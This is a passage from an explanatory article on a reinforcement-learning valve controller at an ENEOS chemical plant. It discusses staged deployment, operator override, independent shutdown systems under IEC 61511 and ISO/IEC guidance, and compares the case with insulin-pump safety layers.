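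An RL algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) now sets both valves. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the algorithm had controlled the column for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS Materials formally adopted it after a field test of almost a year.

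The engineers trained the algorithm on a simulator built from plant data, then checked whether its actions were safe and made sense. For the next six months, the algorithm only recommended valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with Yokogawa's support, describes this as a way to reduce risk and build operators' trust.

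During those six months, engineers could also watch the real column respond to the algorithm's own settings, which they couldn't learn from old records, while a person still approved each setting. But operators could reject the most unusual settings, so engineers never saw what those would have done.

The algorithm now works within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic interlocks remain active. Operators can switch it off and return to normal control at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager says that some operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the algorithm, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

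The companies report these results:

| Period | Reported result |
|---|---|
| January to February 2022 | 840 hours with no manual takeover and no product outside specification |
| The following year | Stable operation through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, with about 40% less steam than manual control |
| More than four years in total | No problems related to the model, including through regular shutdowns and maintenance |

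This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, because the real column includes effects the simulator may have missed. It still leaves considerable uncertainty about rare failures. Even if serious problems occurred at random at a constant rate, four years without one would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 a year at 95% confidence. Yokogawa also installed a more stable version of the controller in April 2022, so the four years don't all apply to the same version.

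Control errors in this task also have fairly mild consequences. The algorithm keeps the level within 5% of its target, and leaving that band mainly threatens product quality. The companies hope to use the method in a polymerisation plant, where a control error could lead to a runaway reaction. The record in Yokkaichi doesn't show that the method would be safe there. It also doesn't show that RL was necessary, because the steam savings are relative to manual operation rather than to a well-tuned MPC.

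### Why the shutdown system is separate

At the ENEOS conference presentation, the plant's production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The process industries have long applied the same principle to conventional controllers. IEC 61511, their international standard for safety shutdown systems, distinguishes the ordinary control system from the safety instrumented system, which takes the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a trip point. The safety system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a controller fault doesn't disable the protection against it.

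The standard reduces risk in layers. It doesn't allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the control system fails that often, the shutdown system fails to act in one out of every 100 emergencies, and the two fail independently, an accident occurs about once in 1,100 years. But if both systems use the same thermometer, and once in 200 years it sticks at a normal value while the reactor overheats, that fault causes more accidents than the independent failures do.

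A learned controller doesn't have to be provably safe if a separate shutdown system backs it up, but it can't rely on that system too often. Pan and colleagues' simulated reactor, for example, would exceed its temperature limit about 200 times a year in continuous use. If each violation required a shutdown, a system that fails once in 100 demands would fail about twice a year. Safety margins on the controller therefore still matter, even with a separate shutdown system.

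The shutdown system also has to suit the actual hazard, unlike the undersized protection in Louisville. A separate system doesn't depend on the learned controller's model, but it can still fail if the engineers misunderstood the process.

International standards bodies have begun to apply these ideas to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that can only affect how often a separate safety function has to act. The ENEOS controller is of the second kind, which is easier to justify because the shutdown logic stays conventional. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

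### Why a pump has no equivalent layer

An insulin pump can protect the patient only by stopping insulin early enough, so it has to rely on a forecast of blood sugar. A chemical reactor's shutdown system can often wait for a measured temperature before acting, because it can also cool the contents, add a substance that stops the reaction or release pressure.

The pump's protections are also less independent of each other. The controller and the automatic suspension usually rely on the same glucose sensor, so a reading that is too high causes errors in both. The FDA's performance requirements for sensors make large errors less likely, but they don't add a separate measurement.

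The last layer is the person, who can notice symptoms, check a finger-prick reading and eat sugar. This works well for an alert adult but less well for a sleeping child. The FDA's guidance therefore tells manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react when a fallback depends on them. Because no independent system can reverse an overdose, an insulin controller needs stronger limits on its doses than a plant controller with the same model error needs on its actions.

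### Which methods have left the simulator

The protections in regular use are mostly fixed rules that engineers can inspect and test. Researchers have tried some learned components on people, but most of the computed margins and proofs for learned controllers have been tested only in simulation:

| Method | Furthest use in these two fields |
|---|---|
| Raised glucose targets, delivery limits, suspension and fallback modes | Cleared insulin controllers |
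| RL within rule-based limits, with separate plant protection | More than four years on one distillation column |
| Neural copies of insulin controllers | Small clinical trials |
| Comparison of glucose changes with a calculation, as in GlucOS | One user for 90 days |
| Margins from Gaussian processes or simulated batches | Simulated fermenters and reactors |
| Conformal error bounds for insulin doses | Virtual patients |
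| Reachable sets and tubes around learned models | Simulated patients, reactors and fermenters |

Companies may use more advanced methods without publishing them. For insulin, outsiders can't tell because the dose limits aren't published. At ENEOS, the published accounts describe rule-based limits but no calculated error bound, so the evidence for safety comes from staged testing, years of operation and the plant's other protections.
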